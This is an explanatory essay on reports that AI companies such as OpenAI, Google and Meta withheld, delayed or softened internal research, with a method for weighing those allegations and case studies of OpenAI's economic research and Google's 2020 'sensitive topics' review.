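# Reports of withheld or reshaped research inside AI companies, and how to read what the companies publish

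## What AI companies publish and how research is said to be held back

Companies that develop large artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, employ many of the scientists who study how those models behave and affect their users. The companies publish part of this work. Since at least 2020, current and former employees have alleged, often through journalists, that their employers blocked, delayed or softened findings that could hurt the company's sales, reputation, legal position or political aims. The companies often deny this, or say they were protecting trade secrets or upholding scientific standards. Most of the allegations remain contested. They matter outside the companies because lawmakers, customers and other scientists have few other sources on how the models behave and affect users.

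### What developers publish

Research papers, the most familiar kind of publication, describe a method and its results in enough detail for other scientists to criticize, and some pass peer review at a journal or conference. In December 2020 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly within a year, among more than 1,000 projects in all, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a reprint of a Reuters story. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted only safety research by leading AI companies and found 80 papers. It left out unpublished work and calls this a potentially significant limitation, since a company may withhold even safety research to avoid helping competitors.

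A system card, which some companies call a "model card", is the safety report a developer publishes about a particular model. It describes how the company built and tested the model. No journal referees it, and the developer has considerable control over its length and publication date. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model publicly available as a "preview" in March 2025 and published a six-page card three weeks later, although it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Company staff write these documents. David Robinson, an OpenAI employee, wrote the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He complained of a culture that rushes from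 launch to launch; OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Economic and usage studies draw on a company's records of how people use its products, sometimes together with surveys. OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), a newsletter, is typical of the lighter ones. It includes an estimate by OpenAI's economists that at least 4 million Americans used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start or run a business, alongside customers' success stories and an invitation to an event. It also includes a less encouraging result from a survey of 5,060 people: 51% of those in jobs for which OpenAI expects demand to grow were concerned that AI would reduce the need for them.

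Some blog posts summarize a paper, and others report results that appear nowhere else. They reach more readers than papers do and usually give less detail about method.

Outsiders depend on what AI companies publish because they cannot produce it themselves. Anyone can question a chatbot that is on sale, but only the developer has its unreleased models, the logs of what users typed and the results of its internal tests. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a situation in which only oil companies held the data on fossil fuels and climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private. Scientists at technology companies generally need approval to publish and work under non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal confidential information. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced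 From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that London staff at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had objected to legally binding limits on what they may say.

An older case from social media shows how completely researchers can depend on a company. When Twitter began to rank users' feeds by algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, later used that group, nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to measure how far the algorithm extended politicians' reach. No university could have created such a group. Researchers who are given a company's data still depend on the company to make it complete. Academics who joined a data-sharing program with Meta waited almost two years for the data, Bak-Coleman and colleagues write, and had published several papers before anyone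 discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Nothing indicates that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no other data to check it against.

### From draft to release

Publication review is the internal approval a paper needs before employees may release it. Companies rarely describe their review process, but the supplement to the Twitter study describes one in unusual detail.

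The authors had the idea in November 2019 and privately wrote down their hypotheses. In December they submitted the project to an internal process that assigns staff time. Managers judged it important and gave the authors more hours for it. If they hadn't, the study could have stalled without anyone forbidding it. When colleagues commented on early results, public policy staff objected that the authors had looked only at the United States and the United Kingdom, so the authors added every other country for which they had enough data, bringing the total to seven. Several teams distrusted the single set of ratings used for the political leaning of news outlets, so the authors licensed another. People outside the research team therefore changed the paper's contents, for reasons most readers would welcome.

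Formal approval came last. Public policy staff considered the manuscript's likely effect on policy. Investor relations staff checked it against the rules on releasing market-sensitive information, and intellectual property lawyers looked for company secrets and for data used without a proper license. Communications staff checked terminology and planned blog posts and tweets, but proposing changes to the interpretation was not part of their role. The authors had nominated two technical reviewers, who judged the science. The review began on 27 August 2020, and a journal editor had the manuscript by 25 September. No reviewer asked for a change. Twitter could have refused permission, but the authors knew of no case where it had. This account comes from people whom Twitter employed or paid, and it describes a paper that met no resistance.

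Two emails from Google, both reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, show the same kind of process going badly. Dean told staff that Google requires two weeks to review a paper, that a team from several departments reads it, and that papers often need changes or turn out to be unsuitable for submission. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, wrote that she had alerted public relations and policy staff before she began writing, and that in two months they had sent her only requests for updates. She was then ordered to retract the paper within about a week. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document but could not tell her who had written it. Dean responded that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline and had ignored relevant research.

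Google employees disputed the two-week rule. According to a staff letter described in Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*, internal data showed that most reviews took place right before the deadline and 41% after it. If that is right, reviewers often didn't enforce the written rule, but a manager could still have invoked it against a particular paper.

A company can change or stop a study long before deciding whether to publish it. Managers can decline to staff it, and lawyers can advise against collecting the data. Under its "sensitive topics" review, Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects. Reviewers can ask for new analyses or wording while the paper is being drafted. Finally, an executive can block or delay its release.

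Reports from 2025 suggest that review has since become heavier at two of the largest laboratories. The Financial Times reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy at DeepMind, citing seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). That autumn The Information, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta had imposed an additional review on FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in heise online's *FAIR*, replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both could be true, since an extra review can slow or alter papers without preventing their publication.

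### Five forms of interference

Allegations about research inside companies often use words such as "suppressed" or "censored" without distinguishing between five different things a company might do.

| Form | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The company refuses to release a finished study. | A team finds that a chatbot gives worse medical advice after an update, and a vice-president forbids publication. |
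| Delayed | The company holds a finished study back for a time. | A paper on security holes left by a coding model comes out ten months late, when a newer model has already replaced it. |
| Reworded | The company has the authors change wording, emphasis or conclusions before release. | "The model misled one user in five" becomes "the model was accurate for most users". |
| Dropped | Staff give up a question before they have a result. | A lawyer advises a team not to ask teenagers how a companion app affects their sleep, and the team never runs the survey. |
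| Limits on outsiders | The company controls what people outside it may publish about its products. | A testing firm examines an unreleased model under a contract that lets the developer strike out any finding. |

Blocked, delayed and dropped studies are all withheld research. A reworded study is reshaped research. Limits on outsiders can produce either.

When a company blocks a study, readers of the public record can't tell that it is missing. Suppose a company's staff finish ten equally sound studies of a product, five of which find harm. If reviewers approve all five reassuring studies but only one of the others, the public sees six accurate papers, five of them reassuring. A publication filter is anything that makes some kinds of results more likely to be published than others. In a critique, Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a possible example. Facebook employees published a study in which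 hate speech fell after the company banned a set of key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, though the company has presumably tried many, so a reader cannot tell whether this was the first attempt or the first that looked successful. Medicine partly addresses this problem with public registries, where researchers announce a trial before they run it. Journals that publish research on technology do not usually require this.

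When a company delays publishing research, the harm depends on what people decide before it comes out. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that DeepMind's internal policies include a six-month embargo on certain papers. Six months matters little for a theorem, but for a fault in a product that millions of people are using, it may cover most of the period in which a warning would be useful.

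Rewording does a different kind of damage because it leaves a misleading entry in the published record. Both sentences in the invented example could be true of the same data, yet a reader would draw opposite lessons from them, and researchers who cite the paper later will repeat the softer one. But if the company changed only the prose, a careful reader can still work out the original finding from the numbers, whereas a blocked study usually comes to light only if someone leaks it.

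A research question that a company drops early leaves the fewest traces. There is no draft to leak, and the company can truthfully say that it has no evidence of harm. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the employees allege that staff deleted evidence and that Meta's lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Meta answered that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy, but that does not address the alleged legal advice.

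Limits on outsiders weaken a check that might expose the other four ways of holding back research. An outside evaluator is an organization independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices, and readers give its findings extra weight because it is independent. According to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what such evaluators publish, citing trade secrets. Terms for data access can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies typically require academics who use their data feeds to delete any post the platform has removed. The stated purpose is privacy, but studies that follow the rule will undercount harmful posts.

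Published research can also be skewed without any interference. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to the statistical thresholds in research on Meta's platforms. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as significant at p < 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than one time in ten. In work on possible harms around the 2020 US election, Meta and its academic partners used a stricter standard that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. A 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform had a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction is sound practice, but holding harms to a stricter standard than benefits is a problem, and it can happen without an executive ordering it.

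### Two opposite mistakes

Given such reports, what may a reader still conclude from the work a company did publish?

Complaints that AI companies withhold or reshape research recur too often to ignore when reading the papers they publish. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource* gathers 6 cases of named insiders and 16 anonymous ones from AI and other large technology companies. Only some concern research, including the allegation that OpenAI held back findings on AI's economic harms. Others concern issues such as child safety or the non-disparagement agreements that forbid former staff to criticize a company. The group worked from public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm anything, so its list is evidence that insiders keep making such claims, but much weaker evidence that any one of them is true. The list also does not show how often companies suppress research.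 Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the known leaks point to much more suppressed work, which is plausible, but nobody outside the companies knows how many studies their staff complete.

It would also be a mistake to dismiss everything a company publishes, because filtering which results appear does not make the published ones false. Some of them are awkward for the publisher. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, and the company's reviewers allowed the paper to be published even though that question was hotly disputed at the time. Dismissing everything would also mean ignoring developers' warnings about their own models. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the leading laboratories "lousy messengers" on AI safety but still thinks it foolish to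 ignore them. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who strongly criticize industry influence, reject an absolute firewall between companies and universities, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get.

Readers can avoid both mistakes by taking several steps before deciding how far to discount a company's published findings, including those that report misbehavior by its own models. They can check what a given report alleges and on what evidence, look for changed wording in the papers it names, and weigh the reasons the company gave. They can also compare the withheld results with the published ones, allow for employees who could not speak, and find out whether outside evaluators were free to publish.

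## Checking the reports about OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI employs economists who study how people use ChatGPT and what AI may do to jobs and growth. Between October 2024 and February 2026, three researchers left the company with complaints about its direction or its limits on research. WIRED and The New York Times also reported that OpenAI was steering away from economic findings that could embarrass it. This is the best-known case of its kind. The evidence ranges from signed statements and an internal memo to accounts from anonymous sources.

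### Five questions

Before deciding whether an allegation is true, a reader needs to know exactly what someone has alleged and how that person knows it. Five questions help establish both.

1. Does anyone name a particular study? If a former employee says that managers blocked a paper on layoffs in call centers, outsiders can ask the company about that paper and watch for it to appear. Nobody can check a claim that the company has "become cautious" in the same way.
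2. Who is the source, and did that person witness the events? A named witness risks a reputation and can answer further questions. An anonymous one may know just as much, but only the reporter can judge how much, or whether the person has a grudge.
3. Did the reporter see a document? A memo fixes what someone wrote at the time, before memories and loyalties changed. It doesn't prove that the writer was right.
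4. What exactly did the company deny? Companies often dispute what a fact means, or describe other good work they do, and leave the fact itself alone. That isn't a confession, since many companies refuse to discuss internal projects at all.
5. Do later reports rest on new sources? Ten articles that cite one original are a single piece of evidence, and even two separate investigations may draw on the same few employees.

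### The departures and the reports, in order

Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he led policy research and then advised executives and the board on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He gave several reasons for leaving in October 2024 in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. One was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules, but for him the constraints had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased about the company and felt he had done much of what he came to do. He could not say which reason mattered most.

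He helped draft the rules, so few people could know them better, but his complaint is general. He did not name a paper that OpenAI had blocked, and he still hoped to publish the one unpublished paper he mentioned, on levels of AI capability, with the company. He was also on good terms with his employer. He thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, for comments on drafts of the post. OpenAI had offered his next venture money and early access to models, and had assured him that it would not review the results before publication. He had not yet decided whether to accept. These ties may have softened his tone, but he is unlikely to have misdescribed the constraints, because two senior executives had a chance to object.

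Fortune (2024) also reported that OpenAI's economic research team had belonged to Brundage's group until shortly before he left, when it moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, the company's first chief economist. The article recalled that Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. That episode involves a particular paper, but Toner was not on the research staff and the paper had already come out, so it is an example of displeasure rather than of withheld research.

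In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* attributes this account to WIRED's sources, so the only phrase readers have from the message is secondhand.

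Kwon's reply is better documented, because WIRED saw the internal Slack message in which he addressed the concerns after Cunningham left. Kwon argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it was putting AI into the world. People expected it to take responsibility for the outcome, he wrote, so it should build solutions as well as point out problems. OpenAI told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. That does not answer the allegation, because a team can cover more subjects and still hold back some of what it finds.

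WIRED also reported that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Gizmodo describes Lehane as an expert in damage control who worked for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase. The economists therefore report, through Chatterji, to the executive responsible for OpenAI's political interests. Lehane would have the means and a reason to interfere with their work, but this reporting line does not prove that he did.

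Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In two years there she had helped shape how it built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained her resignation in a guest essay for The New York Times, which was mainly about advertising. She did not object to advertisements as such, but people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and she warned that an advertising business built on those confidences could manipulate them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports. The essay is relevant here because she also remarked briefly that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, according to Madhyamam's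 *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift*. She wrote this under her own name and from direct experience, but it is an impression of the company's priorities, and coverage of the essay mentions no study that anyone stopped.

The most specific allegation came in April 2026. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, published a long article in The New York Times about the fear that AI will create a "permanent underclass". Several people told her, on condition of anonymity, that Lehane had killed or sidelined research at OpenAI. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on her article, lists five projects:

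- the environmental impact of AI
- the gap between men and women in the use of ChatGPT
- the divide between cities and the countryside in its use
- how ChatGPT steers users' decisions about their careers
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." As Saunders points out, Lehane did not deny that OpenAI had given some kinds of research lower priority, and he presented the choice as a matter of method. Sun's anonymous sources said that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution.

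Lehane's comparison fits some of the five projects better than others. Long-run forecasting of a technology a few years old is speculative, and Saunders himself calls it the project most open to methodological objections. But how much electricity and water data centers use, and what a chatbot tells a 19-year-old to study, are not theoretical questions. Lehane may have used "applied" to mean any work that ends in a product or a policy proposal, in which case his answer comes close to what the anonymous sources said.

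It is hard to tell how much work went into this allegation. Sun writes in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that the article took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews, but those interviews covered AI and work in general, and it is not known how many concerned Lehane. Saunders notes that this is the only part of the article that depends on anonymous sources. There is an innocent explanation for the anonymity. Sun told Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that people at AI companies wanted her to report their economic worries because their employers restrict what they may say. OpenAI staff had also complained about such restrictions in an open letter in 2024.

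### How a claim changes as it spreads

Many readers learned of these allegations from articles about other articles. In the coverage of Cunningham's farewell message, the harshest wording appeared furthest from WIRED's sources. eWeek reported that he described a tension between research and advocacy. Gizmodo reported that he wrote that the team was "pretty much functioning" as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Futurism's *Closed Book* changed this to a team veering away from real research and acting as a "propaganda arm". A podcast, Neural Newscast, then repeated "propaganda arm" and credited Futurism, which had credited WIRED. A listener who had also read the three articles might think four outlets had confirmed the story, but all four depend on WIRED's sources.

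Gizmodo's article also simplifies why people left OpenAI. It opens by saying that at least two employees "reportedly quit over the conflict", while WIRED's sources had called the conflict a contributing cause. It mentions publishing constraints as the reason Brundage left, though he gave two other reasons and declined to rank them.

A reader can correct for this by tracing each "according to" back to someone who spoke to a witness or saw a document. The reports here trace back to two investigations, WIRED's and Sun's. Sun's added the five projects, which WIRED had not reported. But both reporters needed sources who knew about internal decisions on a specialized kind of research. There can't be very many such people, and some may have talked to both reporters. Sun's article therefore gives WIRED's some support, though less than a separate group of witnesses would.

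Other disputes at OpenAI can also be mistaken for confirmation of these reports. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that the researchers said dealing with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. Whoever is right, the dispute does not show that anyone stopped a study of ChatGPT and jobs.

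Here are the answers to the five questions for each claim.

| Claim | A particular study? | Source | Document | Company's answer | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing constraints at OpenAI had become too much (Brundage, 2024) | No | Named, first-hand | His own post | Two executives commented on drafts | Quote his post |
| OpenAI became guarded about unfavorable economic research (WIRED, 2025) | No | Four anonymous people | Kwon's memo, which WIRED saw | It had widened the team's scope | Most cite WIRED; Sun adds new claims, perhaps from some of the same people |
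| The economic team was torn between research and advocacy (Cunningham, 2025) | No | Named, but through anonymous people | Farewell message, which sources described | Kwon: OpenAI should also build solutions | Cite WIRED, often in stronger words |
| OpenAI stopped asking certain questions (Hitzig, 2026) | No | Named, first-hand | Her own essay | No specific study to confirm or deny | Quote her essay |
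| Lehane killed or sidelined five projects (Sun, 2026) | Five topics, no titles | Several anonymous people | None | Lehane gave a reason and did not deny it | Saunders cites Sun |

The specific claims came from anonymous sources, while the people who gave their names made the vaguest ones. Employees could have stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs for describing confidential projects, or anonymous sources could have felt free to exaggerate because nobody could hold them to account. Lehane's answer is some evidence that the claims weren't invented, because executives usually deny an invented list of cancelled projects, and he defended the choice instead.

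### What is documented, alleged and unknown

The documented evidence is limited but useful. Brundage found the publication rules too tight. Kwon responded to staff concerns about economic research by arguing for building solutions, and Lehane told a reporter that he preferred applied to theoretical work. The two executives' statements, made months apart, make it likely that OpenAI's leaders wanted research tied to remedies the company could offer. But in the passages WIRED quoted, Kwon did not tell anyone to withhold a result, and an employer can ask economists to propose remedies without forbidding them to describe the problem.

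Cunningham and the anonymous sources allege that OpenAI avoids certain findings because they would make AI look bad. The company might also have dropped projects because it had too few economists, the methods were weak or lawyers worried about the data. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to check whether Lehane also stopped speculative projects that promised good news, as he should have if he objected to theory, but nobody has reported whether he did.

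OpenAI's own policy proposals make it unlikely that the company was trying to hide the very idea that AI could cost people their jobs. In April 2026 it published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page document that includes proposals for a 32-hour working week, a public wealth fund and extra help for workers that would start automatically when measures of job displacement passed a set level. Saunders still reasonably sees a contradiction, because the proposals depend on assumptions about long-run growth and displacement, and long-run forecasting is among the projects that Lehane reportedly stopped. The company was willing to discuss job losses as a possibility that called for new policies, but that is different from publishing its own measurements of them, which could attract blame.

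The results of the five studies, if there were any, are unknown, and so is how far each project got. "Killed or sidelined" could describe a finished draft, a half-built dataset or a rejected proposal. Nobody has reported how many other projects OpenAI dropped in the same period, or what they were about.

### What OpenAI's economists published

If OpenAI has become more guarded, its publications may show it. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham, Hitzig and four co-authors, is the company's largest and most prominent economic study. Two of the three researchers in this case helped write it, and it came out in the month that Cunningham left. OpenAI had therefore not stopped them from publishing altogether, whatever limits they objected to.

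"How People Use ChatGPT" draws on a sample of more than a million conversations, which software sorted by topic so that no researcher had to read users' messages. By July 2025 about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending some 18 billion messages. The share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year. Practical advice, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages. The paper also uses first names to estimate the balance between men and women. Among users whose names could be classified, about 80% had typically masculine names soon after ChatGPT's launch, but by June 2025 slightly more than half had typically feminine ones.

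Some of these findings are mildly unfavorable to OpenAI. Nearly three-quarters of messages were unrelated to work, and a company that sells ChatGPT to employers might prefer a lower share. Educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use it on the job, which suggests that workers who already do well may gain most. Other results can be read either way. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, which seems to count against critics' fear that people are growing dependent on chatbots, but that is still about 340 million of the 18 billion messages sent each week.

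Nothing in the paper would seriously harm OpenAI, largely because of how the study was designed. Counting the topics of conversations cannot show whether the advice was good, whether users came to depend on it or whether anyone lost a job. The lack of evidence of job losses in the study therefore doesn't indicate whether any occurred.

OpenAI has published more uncomfortable work. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. These are estimates of exposure, and an exposed worker may keep the job and do it faster, but they were easy to turn into alarming headlines. Pamela Mishkin led the economic research team until it moved to Chatterji. In September 2025 another group at OpenAI released GDPval, a test of AI models on tasks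 from 44 occupations. The best performer was Claude Opus 4.1, from its competitor Anthropic, and experts rated its work as good as a professional's or better on just under half of the tasks. OpenAI published this result even though it could hurt its sales and unsettle office workers.

Since WIRED's report, the economists have published findings more favorable to the company. Gizmodo mentions one from around the time of that report, that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. In November 2026 the team reported on more than 1,800 researchers who had used ChatGPT in a summer pilot. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) says those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. OpenAI published that result alongside plans to give more researchers free access.

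Participants' own estimates of time saved are weak evidence, whoever collects them. In a 2025 experiment, METR, Cunningham's new employer, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to treat such estimates with care.

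At the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra in 2026, Chatterji said that the mass job losses people had feared had not appeared, and that software jobs had not shrunk as many expected, 杨 reported in *AI会带来失业？* for a Chinese financial news site. A skeptic would expect OpenAI's economist to say this, but the bank's own researchers also saw no sign of large AI layoffs. Saunders cites a less reassuring figure from Stanford University, a 20% fall since 2022 in the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25. Both can be true, because a profession can hold steady overall while it hires fewer beginners. A reader who followed only OpenAI's public statements could easily miss the fall among young developers.

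The most alarming of these economic papers dates from 2023 and the recent ones are mostly positive, which fits the claim that OpenAI became more guarded. But a handful of papers over three years is too few to show a trend, especially when the technology and its users were changing so quickly.

### When a dropped project is mistaken for a hidden finding

Saunders admits that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the five studies would have found. He still calls the episode "research suppression" and contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which he presents as willing to release research that would embarrass it. Anthropic has published some awkward findings about its own products, but the comparison works only if the five studies would have embarrassed OpenAI. Saunders also takes Sun's reporting to suggest that OpenAI produced long-run forecasts and kept them private, but a project that was "killed or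 sidelined" may never have produced any.

The dropped study of men's and women's use of ChatGPT shows how wrong such a guess can be. Saunders writes that it would have measured who really uses ChatGPT, broken down by gender. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had published an estimate of this showing that the gap between men and women had closed. The dropped project may have looked at something less flattering, such as whether women use ChatGPT less at work or gain less from it, but it may equally have repeated a result that the company was happy to advertise.

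The environmental study is similar. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what an oven uses in a second. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure. A proper study might have confirmed or contradicted it, and in either case would have given outsiders a method to examine.

Saunders also makes a better argument, which does not depend on guessing the results. American states have been passing laws to stop the cost of powering data centers from falling on other customers, and the threshold at which such a law applies, whether 20 megawatts or 50, decides who pays. Legislators set these thresholds using utility filings and the industry's claims, because the companies' own data are private. OpenAI's figures would have improved that debate whichever side they helped. If Sun's sources are right, the five projects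 count as withheld research, and the public has lost something by not seeing them. But a reader weighing OpenAI's published work should treat them as five subjects on which its evidence is missing, not as five unfavorable results.

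## Finding what was reworded in Google's papers

The five projects that OpenAI reportedly dropped left outsiders nothing to read, but outsiders can read a reworded paper and sometimes compare it with an earlier version. Google is the best case for learning how to do this, because in 2020 and 2021 Reuters obtained drafts, internal correspondence and one scientist's list of the changes that lawyers had required.

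### The "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its existing checks of scientists' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. Reuters disclosed the change that December in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, and three employees said the policy began in June. Researchers had to consult lawyers, policy staff and public relations staff first if their subject was on a list of dozens, according to the full story in Insurance Journal. The list included face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that infers people's feelings or opinions) and systems that sort people by race, gender or political affiliation. It also included China, Iran, Israel, religion, COVID-19 and the oil industry, as well as several subjects close to Google's own business, such as location data, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content,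 and bias in Google's services.

Google explained on an internal webpage that seemingly harmless projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". A university might set up a similar review for ethical or legal reasons. But Google also listed reputational issues, so protecting the company's image was a stated purpose of the review.

### Drafts beside published papers

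Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light.

| Subject | In the draft | In the published paper | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | "Concerns" about disinformation, unfair results, too little diversity of content and political polarization; a mention of YouTube | "Accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content"; no Google products | A draft that Reuters saw, and correspondence that someone read to its reporters |
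| Understanding a foreign language | A plainer reference to Google Translate's mistakes | The authors used Google Translate; in a separate sentence, they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations" | One anonymous source |
| Language models that leak their training data | Warnings that leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law | No legal risks | One anonymous source, then an email from an author |

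Shortly before the recommendation paper came out, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean they should "hide from the real challenges". One of the researchers then told the reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products. In the headline of its original story, Reuters included only the manager's first remark and presented it as something Google "told its scientists", although the manager was addressing one group of authors.

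Anyone can read a later version of that paper, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, July 2021). It describes how Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and others changed their recommendation systems, but never mentions YouTube in the body. It does discuss real challenges, criticizing companies for fixing problems one at a time, often after the problems have spread, and warning that a system built to maximize time in an app could increase addiction. The phrase about accurate information, fairness and diversity is also less optimistic in context. In Reuters' summary, recommendation systems can promote these things, but in the 2021 version they are goals that earlier researchers had proposed, along with less addiction and less polarization. Stray and colleagues may have revised that sentence after 2020, but the manager's second remark was probably sincere, though it doesn't explain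 why YouTube had to be left out.

Reuters did not name the translation paper. It was probably *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests of how well software understands Persian. It dates from the right month, three of its authors worked at Google, and it contains the phrase that Reuters quoted. In a version from July 2021, the authors explain that they ran English examples through Google Translate and had Persian speakers check the results. The checkers corrected about two-thirds of the translations in each of two sets. Some corrections may have been tiny, since the authors counted changes of any kind. Still, if this is the right paper, anyone who read those numbers missed little because of the softer wording.

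### What the lawyers changed

The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), is the best documented. It showed that a language model can repeat parts of its training text. The researchers generated 600,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized and found that 604 contained memorized text. One sample gave a person's full name, address, email, phone number and fax number. Larger models memorized more. The researchers came from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four universities.

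A Google employee described the review of this paper as a "long-haul" that took more than 100 emails. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, the Google scientist who was its first author, wrote to hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. Reuters saw his email, and BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) lists the changes he described:

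- "concerns" became "considerations"
- "dangers" became "risks"
- the lawyers deleted references to Google's technology
- they deleted the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content
- they deleted the words "breach" and "sensitive"

Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no problem with the subject but had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately. That explanation is reasonable for some of the changes. "Breach" has legal meanings, and in 2020 nobody knew whether a model that repeated a protected text was infringing copyright. Carlini himself later warned, in a post on privacy and copyright, that the facts in his papers do not replace legal argument. But "concerns" and "considerations" are not legal terms. The deleted finding matters more than any of the swapped words. A page of a recent novel is under copyright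 whether or not it is illegal for a model to reproduce it, so the authors could have reported the leak and left the legal question open.

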